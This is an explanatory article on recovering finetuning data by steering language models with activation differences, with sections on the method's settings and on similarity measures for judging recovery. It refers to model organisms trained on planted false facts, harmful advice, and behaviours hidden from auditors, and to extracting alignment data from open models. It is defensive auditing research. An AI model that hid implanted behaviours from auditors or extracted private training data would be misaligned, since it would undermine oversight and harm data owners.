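# Steering language models with activation differences to recover their finetuning data

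## What it means to recover training data by steering

Finetuning is further training of a language model, usually on a smaller and more specialised collection of texts. People who later use or inspect the finetuned model often have no access to that collection. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, describe a way to recover some of its content from the model. They ran a model before and after finetuning on ordinary web text unrelated to the finetuning data, and found that finetuning had shifted the model's internal state in a consistent way. They then added this shift to the finetuned model's internal state while it generated text. The output resembled the finetuning data, even when the request was unrelated to it.

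One of the models was finetuned on documents full of false advice about baking cakes. With the shift added, it answered a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with a text that opens "Science in a Glass: Cake Baking Method". That output is clearly related to the training documents, but how much of them it recovers depends on whether one means their subject, their claims or their actual words.

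### Tokens, layers and finetuning

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that has 1,600 entries in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At each position, a layer computes an update from the current vector and information from earlier tokens, then adds it to the vector. This running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a probability for each possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

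A model's weights are the numbers that determine what each layer computes, and they change only during training. Its activations are the vectors it computes while processing a text, so they differ from one text to the next.

Full finetuning adjusts all the weights. Most of the models that Minder and colleagues studied were instead finetuned with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original weights fixed, trains small matrices, and adds their product to the weights. If W is a d × d weight matrix, LoRA learns a d × r matrix B and an r × d matrix A, and the model computes with W + BA. For d = 2,048 and r = 16, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of about 4.2 million. Minder and colleagues also retrained three models with full finetuning and found a slightly stronger shift, so LoRA alone does not explain the shift.

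The "original model" here is the model just before the finetuning under study. In most of these experiments, it is already a chat model, meaning that its developer has trained it to answer users.

### Steering

Steering leaves the weights alone and changes the activations. During generation, at a chosen layer, one adds a fixed vector to the residual stream:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the residual-stream vector at some position, v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength. The later layers compute with h′ in place of h. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives the usual reasons for steering: it tends to need less data than finetuning, takes little compute to apply and leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

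The common explanation for why adding a vector changes a model's output in a meaningful way is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that the model encodes concepts such as sentiment or truthfulness as directions in the space of activations. Moving along a direction then strengthens or weakens the concept. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, a survey of the field, find good evidence that some concepts are encoded this way, but much weaker evidence that all of them are. Models seem to encode the state of a game board, for example, in a highly non-linear way. Models may also encode more concepts than the space has dimensions, in which case moving along one direction can affect other concepts.

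### Where the steering vector comes from

An early use of the term is in Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*. For a target sentence x, they froze the weights of a small GPT-2 model and optimised a vector v, starting from a random one, to maximise log p(x | v), the log probability that the steered model assigns to the whole sentence. With the optimised vector added, the model reproduced the sentence almost perfectly. But the optimisation requires the target sentence, so a vector of this kind cannot recover a text that the researcher does not already have.

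The same study shows how steering strength affects output. Subramani and colleagues averaged the vectors for 100 negative reviews, subtracted the average for 100 positive ones, and added the result to the vector for the sentence "the taste is excellent!" At strengths of 0.5 and 1.0, the output didn't change. At 1.5 it got stuck repeating that the taste was bitter, and at 2.0 it became a fluent sentence calling the taste unpleasant. Higher strengths often reduce fluency.

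Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, made steering vectors without the search. They ran one model on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracted the activations at one layer to get the vector. Adding this vector changed the model's continuation of "I hate you because" from an insult to a declaration of love. A vector for weddings, added at the best layer, raised the share of GPT-2 XL's completions containing wedding-related words from about 2 percent to more than 90 percent. Rimsky and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged the differences over hundreds of prompt pairs to reduce the noise in any single pair. They also added the vector at every position after the prompt, whereas Turner and colleagues added theirs at the start of the text. In both methods, the researcher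 chooses the contrast and so knows in advance what the vector should bring out.

Minder and colleagues take the difference between two models in place of two prompts. Both models read the same text, and the activation difference at layer ℓ and position j is

δ(ℓ, j) = h_finetuned(ℓ, j) − h_original(ℓ, j)

The steering vector is the average of this activation difference over many unrelated texts. If the steered output has a topic even though nobody specified one, the topic may come from what finetuning changed, from tendencies the model had before finetuning, or from the prompt. Distinguishing these sources requires control experiments.

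Turner and colleagues made a table that sorted earlier methods by where the vector comes from and by whether it modifies weights or activations. For vectors that come from differences after finetuning, they listed a method that modifies weights and put "N/A" under activations. The work that fills the "N/A" cell became public in September 2025. The paper followed in October, and ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, accepted it for 2026.

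### Domain, fact and verbatim recovery

The cake model's training set consists of 40,000 generated documents of about 500 tokens each, which all promote the same seven claims. Three of the claims are that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F, that butter should come straight from the freezer, and that a cake needs a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract. The three replies below, one for each level of recovery, are invented examples of how a model might answer the request for a joke.

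Domain recovery means that the output matches the topic and format of the finetuning data:

> *Invented output:* Technical Bulletin 14: Precision Methods for Layer Cakes. This guide sets out professional standards for oven calibration and batter density. Preheat to 350°F.

Like the training documents, this is a technical document about cakes, but the temperature it gives is ordinary and it contains none of the seven claims.

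Fact recovery means that the output states specific claims from the data:

> *Invented output:* The physicist could not say where the electron was. The barista knew exactly where the butter was, because it stayed in the freezer until mixing, with the oven preheated to 450°F.

Two of the claims are there, in new wording and inside a joke. An output can therefore recover facts without recovering the format.

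Verbatim recovery means that the output repeats long passages of the data word for word:

> *This output is invented.* Of the forty pastry chefs we interviewed, all but two preheat to 450°F. Several keep their butter in the freezer until the mixer is running, and one measures vanilla only by the quarter cup.

Text generated by a steered model would count as recovered training data only if a training document contained the same passage in the same words, and confirming this requires searching the documents. Even text that sounds specific is not enough evidence, because a model that has learned the claims can write new sentences about them.

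By these definitions, the real output whose title is about a cake-baking method is domain recovery. It has the topic and look of a technical document, but the excerpt that Minder and colleagues print contains none of the seven claims. Their summaries also describe recovery at this level. In the abstract on the conference website, under the title *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in the Activation Differences*, they write that steering lets them "recover the format and general content" of the data. In the paper's own abstract, they write more cautiously that steering produces text similar to that format and content.

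Facts matter in grading how well an AI agent, given the steered outputs and other evidence, can describe what a model learned in finetuning. For models like the cake one, a description earns 2 points out of 5 for the rough topic and more for individual claims. The grading scheme distinguishes claims stated exactly from claims stated only in generalised form. A claim counts as exact if its content matches, even if the wording differs, so even the top grade is not evidence of verbatim recovery.

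### The four kinds of model organism

Checking whether steering has recovered a model's training data requires knowing what that data was. Minder and colleagues therefore used 33 model organisms, which are models trained to have a known unusual property so that others can test methods on them. The organisms came from seven original models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters.

| Kind | Finetuning data | Organisms | Original models |
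|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic documents | Generated documents that assert one of five sets of false facts | 20 | Qwen3 1.7B, Qwen3 32B, Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 1B |
| Harmful advice | Bad advice on medicine, on finance or on extreme sports | 6 | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B |
| Number sequences | Lists of numbers that pass on a preference for cats | 1 | Qwen2.5 7B |
| Word guessing | Games in which the model gives hints about a secret word | 6 | Qwen3 1.7B, Gemma 2 9B |

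The researchers trained the synthetic-document models themselves and took the other 13 from earlier studies. Besides the cake advice, one set of documents falsely claims that Kansas voted 52 to 48 percent in 2022 to remove abortion protections, when voters rejected the measure. Another claims that Roman concrete is durable because it absorbs methane. The remaining two concern the approval of a drug for the nerve disease ALS and a code comment that makes human reviewers skip what follows. These document sets are full of names, dates and percentages, which makes them the best material for distinguishing fact recovery from domain recovery.

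The harmful-advice models come from research on emergent misalignment, the finding that a model finetuned on bad advice in one narrow field can start to behave badly in unrelated ones. The word-guessing models have learned to help a user guess a secret word (*smile*, *leaf* or *gold*) without revealing it.

The number-sequence model fits the three levels badly. A model with a preference for some object generates lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists picks up the preference, an effect known as subliminal learning. Steering a model that has picked up a preference for cats produces text about cats. This text reveals an effect of the training, but it doesn't recover the topic and format of the training data, any claim in them, or their wording, because the data contain only numbers. Minder and colleagues leave this model out when they measure how similar steered text is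 to the training data.

### Who would use the method

The method reads and alters activations, so using it requires the weights of both models. An auditor could have these when a company publishes a finetuned version of an open-weight model but keeps the data private. Minder and colleagues designed their tests to match this case by treating the purpose of the finetuning as unknown and assuming no access to the data. Domain recovery can already help such an auditor decide what to ask the model about next. Accusing the company of training on a particular document would require verbatim recovery.

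Researchers who build or study model organisms treat them as stand-ins for models that acquire some bad property during broad, ordinary training. If an organism carries traces of its training topic even while it processes random web pages, a method for inspecting models may succeed on it because of those traces, which the models it stands in for would not have. Minder and colleagues found little or no comparable trace after broad chat training, and they warn that narrowly finetuned organisms may not be realistic substitutes for models trained that way.

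## Computing the activation difference and steering with it

Minder and colleagues call their method the Activation Difference Lens (ADL). It steers the model with the average activation difference and also translates that vector into tokens in two ways. No step uses the finetuning data, but several settings affect how much of the data's content appears in the output.

### Averaging over web texts

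The researchers take 10,000 samples of general web text, the sort of text on which developers pretrain language models. Both models read every sample. At the middle layer, which is layer 14 in a model with 28 layers, the researchers compute the activation difference at each of the first five token positions. If δᵢ(j) is the activation difference on text i at position j, the average over texts is

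δ̄(j) = (1/N) Σᵢ δᵢ(j), with N = 10,000 and j = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4

They average over texts but not over positions, so each finetuned model yields five steering vectors.

Averaging the activation differences keeps what they have in common across texts. In a toy model whose vectors have four entries, the differences at some position for two texts might be (0.5, −0.4, 0.3, −0.2) and (0.1, −0.4, −0.3, 0.2), which average to (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0). The last two entries depended on the text and cancelled, while the second was the same for both texts and is unchanged. With 10,000 unrelated texts, the average is mostly a shift that finetuning causes regardless of the input text.

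At the first position (position 0), the vector depends on a single token. Some tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens), including Gemma 3 1B's, put the same start-of-text marker before every text. The activation difference at position 0 is then identical for all 10,000 texts, so averaging doesn't change it. Even at position 4, the vector depends on only five tokens, which are seldom enough to tell what a web page is about.

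### Rescaling the difference

Finetuning may shift activations by a lot or a little, and typical activations are larger in some models than in others. Minder and colleagues therefore give every average difference the same length relative to the model's activations before they steer with it. The length, or norm, of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Let η be the average norm of the finetuned model's activations at the chosen layer. The steered activation is then

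h′ = h + α · η · δ̄(j) / ‖δ̄(j)‖

At a steering strength α of 1, the added vector is as long as a typical activation. The researchers add the same vector at every token position, including far into the answer, even though they measured it at one of the first five positions of a web page.

They leave out the first three tokens of each text when computing η, because the activations there often have unnaturally high norms. They think the likely cause is attention sinks, which are positions, usually at the start of a text, that receive a lot of attention regardless of their content. A few such tokens can badly distort an average. For example, nine activations with a norm of 20 and one with a norm of 2,000 have an average norm of 218, which is far from all ten values. The differences at the first three positions can still serve as steering vectors, because rescaling discards their original length.

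For the toy average (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0), with η = 20 and α = 0.6, the calculation runs as follows:

1. The norm of the average difference is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5.
2. Dividing by 0.5 gives (0.6, −0.8, 0, 0), which has a norm of 1.
3. Multiplying by the average norm of 20 gives (12, −16, 0, 0).
4. Multiplying by the steering strength of 0.6 gives (7.2, −9.6, 0, 0), the vector to add.

At a position where the residual stream is (10, 10, 10, 10), the later layers would then compute with (17.2, 0.4, 10, 10).

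The added vector has a norm of 12, which is 24 times the norm of the shift that finetuning produced. Finetuning moved the activations by 2.5 percent of their typical length, and steering moves them by a further 60 percent. If the average difference had been a hundred times smaller but pointed in the same direction, the steering vector would have been the same. Successful steering is therefore evidence of the shift's direction but provides little evidence of its size.

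### Searching for the steering strength

If α is too low, the output does not change, as Subramani and colleagues saw in GPT-2, and if it is too high, the text becomes incoherent. The usable range differs between models and even between vectors from the same model, so Minder and colleagues search for α automatically for each vector. They use GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, to check whether a text is coherent.

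The search starts with one open request and a range of strengths from 0 to 100. At each strength tested, the finetuned model writes 10 answers at a temperature of 1.2. (Temperature sets how random the choice of tokens is, and values above 1 make unlikely tokens more likely to be chosen.) If the judge accepts at least 8 of the 10, the search continues in the upper half of the remaining range; otherwise, it continues in the lower half. After 10 steps, the search gives a limit, π₁. The researchers repeat the search for two more requests, this time from 0 to 2π₁ and in 5 steps, and use the mean of the three limits as α. The three requests ask for a story, weekend activities and a topic of conversation.

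Suppose that for one request the answers stay coherent up to a strength of 0.6. A standard binary search tries 50, 25, 12.5 and so on down to 0.78, and all seven fail. It then accepts 0.39 and 0.59 and rejects 0.68, so π₁ is 0.59, to a resolution of about 0.1. The searches for the other two requests cover the range from 0 to 1.17, to a resolution of about 0.04. If they arrive at 0.48 and 0.73, the mean is 0.60, the strength used in the calculation above.

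The test is noisy because it uses only ten answers per strength. A strength at which 70 percent of answers would be coherent in the long run has a 38 percent chance of passing, and one at which 90 percent would be coherent has a 7 percent chance of failing. A wrong decision early on permanently rules out half the range, and since the later searches stop at 2π₁, a first limit that is far too low also keeps α low. The mean can also exceed the limit for one of the requests. In the example, at a strength of 0.60, answers to the request with a limit of 0.48 will be incoherent more often than the test allows.

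The search is cheap for small models. It takes 200 short answers per vector, or 1,000 for all five positions.

Once α is chosen, the steered finetuned model answers each of 20 fixed requests five times at a temperature of 1.1. This is slightly lower than the temperature used during the search, which should make the text a little more coherent. Besides the joke about the barista, the requests include a story set at an Icelandic lighthouse and a letter from Cleopatra to future women leaders. Requests for a dinner menu with a dessert and a plan for a child's birthday party could both bring up cake without steering, so it matters to compare the steered answers with unsteered answers to the same requests.

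### Coherence as the selection criterion

In its method section, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* describes the search as finding the highest steering strength that maintains coherence, but in its appendix it describes the search as maximising coherence. Taken literally, maximising coherence would favour hardly steering at all. The binary search matches the description in the method section.

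The judge receives neither the finetuning data nor a description of them, so a high similarity score for the steered text cannot come from choosing the strength that best matches the data. If the researchers had instead tried many strengths and kept the one whose output was closest to the data, that selection would have produced some of the similarity. They would also have needed the data, which the auditor in their scenario does not have.

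The drawback is that the strongest readable output may not be the most informative. A title page full of phrases about professional baking is coherent, and so is a paragraph telling bakers to preheat to 450°F, so the search does not distinguish between them. It might even select the title page, since a strong vector pushes towards the topic at every token. A weaker vector could make it easier for the model to state a claim. Minder and colleagues do not report how fact recovery changes with steering strength, so their outputs may understate how much the same vectors can recover.

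The instructions to the judge also limit what the search can find, because the judge has to decide whether an answer is "coherent English prose". Lists of numbers, program code or text in another language might fail this test even if they reproduced the finetuning data perfectly, and the search would then lower the strength even though steering was recovering the data. For example, the judge would probably rate a steered output from the cat model as incoherent if it had the format of that model's number sequences.

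One of the sample texts labeled coherent in the judge's instructions begins "Bakery and Culinary Insights: Special Recipe Techniques Workshop" and continues with similar titles. It closely resembles steered output from the cake model. The judge doesn't write the model's answers, so the sample can't put cakes into them, but it may lead the judge to accept repetitive baking titles that it would otherwise reject. The search could then choose a higher steering strength for the cake model than it would with a stricter judge. The other document sets are somewhat cleaner tests of the search because the instructions contain no such sample for them.

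### The layer

Minder and colleagues chose the middle layer because earlier research suggested that middle layers hold the richest representations. To check the choice, they repeated the analysis at 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of the depth of Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B, using the documents on cakes, the ALS drug and the Kansas vote. Steering worked best at the middle layer and got worse towards the last one. But when they translated the vector into tokens with tools such as Patchscope, the tokens became more relevant to the finetuning data with depth and were most relevant at the last layer.

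The choice of layer probably matters because it determines how much of the network can still process the added vector. After the last layer, the model only converts the activation vector into a score for each token, so a fixed vector added there raises the scores of roughly the same tokens regardless of the text so far. That is useful for getting a list of topic words but bad for writing a document. A vector added at the middle layer still passes through half of the network, which can combine it with the request and the sentence in progress.

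The middle layer is a compromise for getting both steered text and token lists, and the researchers suspect a slightly deeper layer might do even better. Their evidence comes only from synthetic documents and two models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. For a larger model, or one finetuned on chat answers, trying two or three layers would be safer than relying on this result.

### The token position

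The researchers also extended the analysis from the first 5 positions to the first 128, using three small models finetuned on synthetic documents. The most informative position depended on the model and the document set. Later positions generally carried less information about the finetuning data, but still carried some.

They then gave an AI agent the results from a single position, including five steered texts, and graded its description of the finetuning. The grades were roughly the same for the first few positions. They varied more further into the text, but the agent could still learn something about the finetuning.

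The reason the information fades is less clear. Later in a text, the preceding words give more indication of the topic, say a football match, and the model may apply less of the shift it learned from baking documents. Its activations may also differ from the original model's in ways that depend more on the text, so less of the difference would remain after averaging. Minder and colleagues do not test these explanations. An auditor cannot know the best position in advance, but computing five vectors takes hardly more computation than computing one, and the steered text from each is quick to read.

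### The models to subtract

An auditor may not have the exact model from which the finetuning started, so Minder and colleagues tried using the pretrained model from before the developer's chat training instead. The activation difference then reflects both the chat training and the narrow finetuning, and is much larger. They tested a Qwen and a Llama model on all five document sets. Steering had a weaker effect than with the original model, but it still made the text clearly more similar to the finetuning data, and the agent's grades did not change significantly. An approximate match for the original model can therefore be good enough, at least when the finetuning under study is narrow and came last.

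The subtraction requires that both models have vectors of the same size and that a given position holds the same token in both. Finetuning normally changes neither, but the models' tokenizer settings may differ. If only one tokenizer adds a start-of-text marker, the tokens are shifted by one position, and the subtraction at position 0 compares the marker with the first word of the web page. Because the marker is the same for every text, its contribution does not cancel in the average, and the rescaling turns the error into a full-length steering vector. This vector may still change the output, so the mistake is easy to miss. Comparing the token IDs from both tokenizers before subtracting is enough to catch it.

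Chat templates can cause similar trouble. A template is the fixed format a chat model expects for a conversation, with markers where each turn begins and ends. Plain web text needs no template, so the extraction step avoids the problem. An analyst who wraps the texts in one anyway has to use the same template for both models, and the first five positions will hold markers instead of web text. In the steering step, only the finetuned model runs, and the requests should follow its own template. With the wrong template, even unsteered answers may be incoherent, and the strength search will settle on too low a value. These problems follow from the arithmetic of the method, but Minder and colleagues report no experiments with mismatched tokenizers or templates, so it is unknown how often they spoil a result.

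### When the steered text is unusable

Too much steering typically makes the model repeat itself. Steering adds the same vector at every token, and each on-topic word the model writes becomes part of its context, which makes similar words more likely. The judge's instructions include examples of extreme steering, such as an exclamation of surprise that starts readable and then turns into a row of asterisks.

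The search removes the worst of this but leaves some repetition in the selected outputs, partly because the instructions allow it in moderation. An agent that examined the cat model wrote that steering overstimulated "cat, purr, love" and produced repetitive phrases. Such output is good evidence of a topic but contains too few complete statements to help recover facts.

Too little steering is harder to notice than too much, because the answers look normal. If a vector disrupts the text even at low strengths, the search ends with α near zero, and the output resembles the unsteered model's. A reader who sees only the output could conclude that finetuning left no trace. Reporting α with the text guards against this, and so does generating a few answers at a somewhat higher strength, even if they contain errors.

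No single steering strength would suit all models. In Minder and colleagues' experiments, smaller models generally became incoherent at lower strengths than larger ones, even after rescaling. Model size affected the strength at which this happened far more than the choice between two automated judges did. A strength copied from a 32-billion-parameter model could make a 1-billion-parameter model's text incoherent.

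### Code and related methods

The code is public in aisilab's *Diffing Toolkit*, a framework for comparing a language model with its finetuned versions. The toolkit has a directory for ADL and a script for reproducing the paper's experiments. The script assumes a cluster that uses the job scheduler SLURM and needs adapting to run elsewhere. A dashboard lets users try steering vectors on the original or the finetuned model. The paper describes adding the vector to "all token positions during generation", which could include or exclude the tokens of the request, so replicating the method exactly requires checking the code.

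The toolkit also offers other ways to amplify what finetuning changed. One applies principal component analysis (PCA) to the activation differences and lets users steer with the resulting directions. PCA finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Standard PCA first subtracts the average, which would remove the constant shift that ADL relies on and pick out changes that depend on the text. The two methods could therefore bring out different parts of the same finetuning.

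Another option, for LoRA models only, is to amplify the weight change. The model computes with W + cBA instead of W + BA, where c is greater than 1. This strengthens everything the finetuning changed, including effects that vary between texts and cancel out when activation differences are averaged.

*Diff Mining* (2026) compares models' logits instead of their activations. Logits are the scores that a model gives to every possible next token before it turns them into probabilities. The method lists the tokens that finetuning made more or less likely, and, like ADL, it works on text unrelated to the finetuning data. Its use of logits fits the finding that token readings are best at the last layer, right before the model computes its logits. Because the method needs only these scores, an auditor could use it without the weights if the company exposes the scores. The list of tokens can point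 to a topic, but the auditor still has to work out what the training documents claim about it.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) presents two more methods. One subtracts the original model's weight matrices from the finetuned model's and keeps only the strongest direction of each difference, on the idea that finetuning concentrates a new behaviour there. The other amplifies the difference between the two models' logits during generation, so that tokens too unlikely to appear in normal output can appear. The paper tests the methods on AuditBench, a collection of 56 model organisms with 14 implanted behaviours, all trained not to admit to them. On the organisms trained with synthetic documents, the weight-based method improved substantially on the best earlier results.

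## Measuring how close the output comes to the training data

The main evidence in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that steered text resembles the finetuning data is an automatic similarity test. The test uses an embedding model, a separate neural network that turns a text into a single vector. Texts with similar content get vectors that point in similar directions. Minder and colleagues use a small public model, Qwen3 Embedding 0.6B, and compare two texts by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of their vectors divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.

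### The similarity test

The researchers generate five answers to each of the 20 fixed requests, which gives 100 steered texts per steering vector. They then draw 500 texts from the finetuning data and average the similarity between each steered text and each of the 500. With all 100 answers, this covers 50,000 pairs. If the finetuning data are conversations, they use only the assistant's replies.

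The average means little on its own, because the scale depends on the embedding model and on how varied the data are. Minder and colleagues therefore report three comparisons:

- The similarity of unsteered answers to the finetuning data shows how much resemblance the requests and the finetuned model produce without steering.
- The similarity of both steered and unsteered answers to 500 samples of ordinary chat data shows whether steering makes the text more similar to the finetuning data in particular or to any text.
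- The similarity of the finetuning texts to each other shows how narrow the data are and gives a rough idea of what a high score would be.

Steered answers were much closer to the finetuning data than unsteered answers. The published averages combine all variants of each kind of model organism, such as the five sets of false facts, so poor results on one set may not be visible. For a subset of the organisms, the researchers also chose the steering strength using Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite instead of GPT-5 nano to judge coherence, and steering still clearly raised the similarity.

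The unsteered comparison is easier to beat for some organisms than for others. A normal answer to a request for a joke or a birthday plan differs from a technical document in both format and topic, so a steered answer can become more similar to the synthetic documents just by looking like a document. The harmful-advice models learned from chat replies, and their unsteered answers already have roughly that format, so a rise in similarity more likely comes from the topic.

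### Two steered answers

The printed examples make the score easier to interpret. The two below are the openings of answers to the request for a two-sentence joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

After its title, the cake model's answer continues with a garbled heading and the words "Hot Vanilla". One of the seven training claims is about using a quarter of a cup of vanilla, but most cake recipes include vanilla, so mentioning it without the amount does not count as fact recovery. The words "Science in a Glass" in the title may come from the request, since they suit a barista and a physicist better than a cake. If so, the model was fitting the topic to the request rather than reciting a document.

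The other example comes from a Qwen2.5 7B model finetuned on risky financial advice. Its answer includes the question "Triple the risk to make returns?" and, later, the claim "High-growth stocks help you earn big." It matches the training data in topic and also in slant, because it recommends risk without a warning. This is a useful form of domain recovery, since an auditor would learn both what the advice is about and that something is wrong with it.

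It is harder to tell whether the answer also recovers facts for the financial model than for the cake model. Minder and colleagues have no list of claims for the harmful-advice models like the one for the cake documents, and their grading scheme covers only the topic, how bad the advice is and the misalignment it may cause. One would have to find a particular recommendation in the training replies and check whether the steered text repeats it.

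Both excerpts are shorter than 20 words, so the rest of either answer could contain specific claims, and both were picked as illustrations. They show that steering can bring out the topic in an answer to an unrelated request, but not how often it brings out anything more specific.

### Why generic text can score higher than a copy

When the similarity score is averaged over the training texts, a higher score does not always mean better recovery, and an exact copy of one training document may not score highest.

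Suppose the N training texts have embeddings x₁, …, x_N, all of length 1. Let μ be the mean of these embeddings and m the length of μ. Another text, whose embedding u also has length 1, then has an average similarity to the training texts of

(1/N) Σᵢ u · xᵢ = u · μ = m cos θ

where θ is the angle between u and μ. The individual training texts have dropped out, and only their mean affects the score.

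Suppose the model copies a randomly chosen training text. The copy's expected score is the average of xₖ · μ over all k, which is μ · μ = m². A text whose embedding points along the mean has θ = 0 and scores m, which is higher than m² unless all the training texts have the same embedding, in which case m = 1. If m is 0.8, the text along the mean scores 0.80 and the copy scores 0.64 on average.

A general document can have a higher average similarity to the training texts than an exact copy of one of them. In an example with two training texts, a document about ovens has the embedding (0.8, 0.6) and one about butter has (0.8, −0.6). The first entry stands for "technical document about cakes", and the second separates ovens from butter. An exact copy of the oven document has a similarity of 1 to the original and 0.28 to the butter document, for an average of 0.64. A document about cakes in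 general, with the embedding (1, 0), has a similarity of 0.8 to both, for an average of 0.8.

A text can score higher than the average copy without pointing exactly along the mean, which perhaps no real text does. It only needs cos θ to be greater than m, which for m = 0.8 means an angle below about 37 degrees. Steering may well favour such texts, because adding the same vector at every token and for every request pushes the output towards what the training documents have in common.

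The training set's similarity to itself is therefore a poor target. It is almost exactly m², and its square root, m, is the highest score any text can reach. Leaving out the comparison of each text with itself changes the self-similarity only from 0.640 to 0.639 for 500 texts. Steered text that scores above the self-similarity is more typical of the data than the average training text, but it is not closer to the data in any useful sense. A lower score doesn't rule out that the steered text contains a copy of an unusual training document.

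Averaging the scores over all outputs hides more information. If 99 answers score 0.50 and one copy of the training data scores 0.64, the average is 0.5014, so the copy is easy to miss even though it might be the most important output of the experiment. The average can also be the same for 100 varied documents as for one document written 100 times.

The test can also undervalue fact recovery. A joke that mentions frozen butter and a 450°F oven states two of the training claims, but because it is a joke, its embedding will probably be further from the technical documents than the embedding of a bulletin with no false claims.

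Despite these limits, the test and the printed examples together establish that steering recovers the domain. Training texts share a topic and format, so these determine much of the mean, and steered answers are much closer to it than unsteered ones. The test provides no evidence that steering recovers training text verbatim, and Minder and colleagues report no measure of word-for-word overlap. The evidence that steering recovers facts comes from a different experiment, in which an AI agent describes the finetuning after reading the steered text.

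Other measures do separate the levels. The table gives the expected results of four of them for three kinds of output from the cake model.

| Measure | Bulletin about cakes with no training claims | Joke with two training claims | Copy of a whole training document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity to the training set | High | Lower | High, but often below the bulletin |
| Similarity to the closest training document | High | Lower | 1 |
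| Longest run of tokens shared with a training document | Short | Short | The whole document |
| Training claims stated | 0 of 7 | 2 of 7 | All that the document contains |

### Searching for the closest document

The simplest fix is to replace the average with the maximum, which measures how similar an output is to its nearest training document. In the example with two texts, the copy then scores 1 and the general cake document scores 0.8, so the copy correctly ranks higher.

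*Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used this measure on a large scale, though without steering. The study used OLMo 2, a language model with published training data. The markers of a chat template usually appear only in a model's chat training. Barbero and colleagues gave the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 only the markers that open a user's turn and let it continue. It generated a user's question and often an answer. They generated a million such texts and used a Google embedding model to compare each one with all 939,000 examples from the model's supervised finetuning.

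Many outputs were close to a training example. One is a multiple-choice question with five options for the value of y in (12)³ × 6⁴ ÷ 432 = y. The closest training example has the same question and the same correct answer, 5184, but differs in the four wrong options and some of the surrounding words. The two have an embedding similarity of 0.986. Barbero and colleagues count an output as memorised if its similarity is at least 0.95, a threshold they chose by reading samples at different levels of similarity.

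Such a search has to cover the whole training set. The 500 texts in the steering experiment are enough to estimate an average, but they are only 1.25 percent of the cake model's 40,000 documents, so if a steered answer copied one document, the sample would very likely not include it.

A high score for the nearest document also doesn't prove copying. When OLMo 2 started from only its start-of-text marker, without the marker for a user's turn, its outputs had an average score of 0.857. With the full opening, the average was 0.892. Both figures come from 1,000 outputs. The chat opening brings the text closer to the chat data, but text that the researchers did not prompt to resemble those data already scores nearly as high. The problem is worse with the synthetic documents, because there are 40,000 of them about the same seven claims, and almost any text about professional cake baking would be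 close to one of them. A comparison with held-out documents would show how close a text can get without having been in the training set.

The measure tolerates small differences, which suits some purposes better than others. Barbero and colleagues wanted to know whether a competitor could extract useful training examples, and different wrong options in a maths question hardly matter for that purpose. In the cake documents, however, changing 350°F to 450°F turns ordinary advice into a false claim, and an embedding model may give two recipes that differ only in that number nearly identical embeddings. Nearest-document similarity can therefore find candidates for fact or verbatim recovery, but someone still has to compare the texts.

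### Matching the words

Levenshtein distance is the usual way to compare texts as strings. It counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions of characters needed to turn one text into the other. Dividing this count by the length of the longer text and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity between 0 and 1. The two versions of the maths question score 0.699, so the pair would not count as memorised under a common threshold of 0.9. Hardly any of 100,000 outputs from OLMo 2 passed that threshold.

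Barbero and colleagues conclude that string matching undercounts extraction by at least a factor of ten. That follows if text with the same meaning as the training data counts as extracted. If only word-for-word repetition counts, most of the additional cases that the embeddings find should be excluded. A study that reports only string matching misses the paraphrases, while one that reports only embedding similarity does not distinguish paraphrases from copies.

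Levenshtein similarity is a flawed measure of verbatim recovery because it compares whole texts. In the maths example, the sentence that poses the problem is identical in both versions, but the score is low because the surrounding text differs. Longer outputs also consistently got lower scores. If a steered model wrote a paragraph of its own and then copied one from a training document, the score could be low despite the copy.

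One way to avoid this is to find the longest run of consecutive tokens that an output shares with any training document, starting anywhere in either text. Of the measures here, this is the most direct for verbatim recovery, and it is easy to interpret because one can print the shared passage next to its source.

The longest matching run misses near-copies. If a model reproduces 60 tokens but changes one in the middle, the longest run is about 30. Short runs also turn up without any memorisation, because baking texts share phrases such as "preheat the oven to". The synthetic documents probably contain many such phrases, because a language model wrote them all from the same short list of claims. A run of 50 tokens, a tenth of a typical cake document, would be much harder to explain as a stock phrase. Researchers should set the threshold length before they look at the outputs, because otherwise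 they can always find one that some output passes.

For a fixed length, the extraction rate is the share of outputs that contain a run at least that long. Coverage is the share of training documents that appear in the outputs. A model that writes the same memorised document every time has an extraction rate of 100 percent, but its coverage of the cake data would be 1 in 40,000. An auditor looking for proof that a company used a certain collection might need only one passage, while someone trying to reconstruct the collection needs high coverage.

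Barbero and colleagues measured coverage by searching their million outputs for the best match to each training example, using embeddings. Coverage was very uneven. Examples were more likely to be recovered if similar ones had appeared in earlier stages of training, or if the data contained several versions of the same problem. Coverage can only rise as a model generates more text, so a fair comparison of two methods requires the same number of outputs from each.

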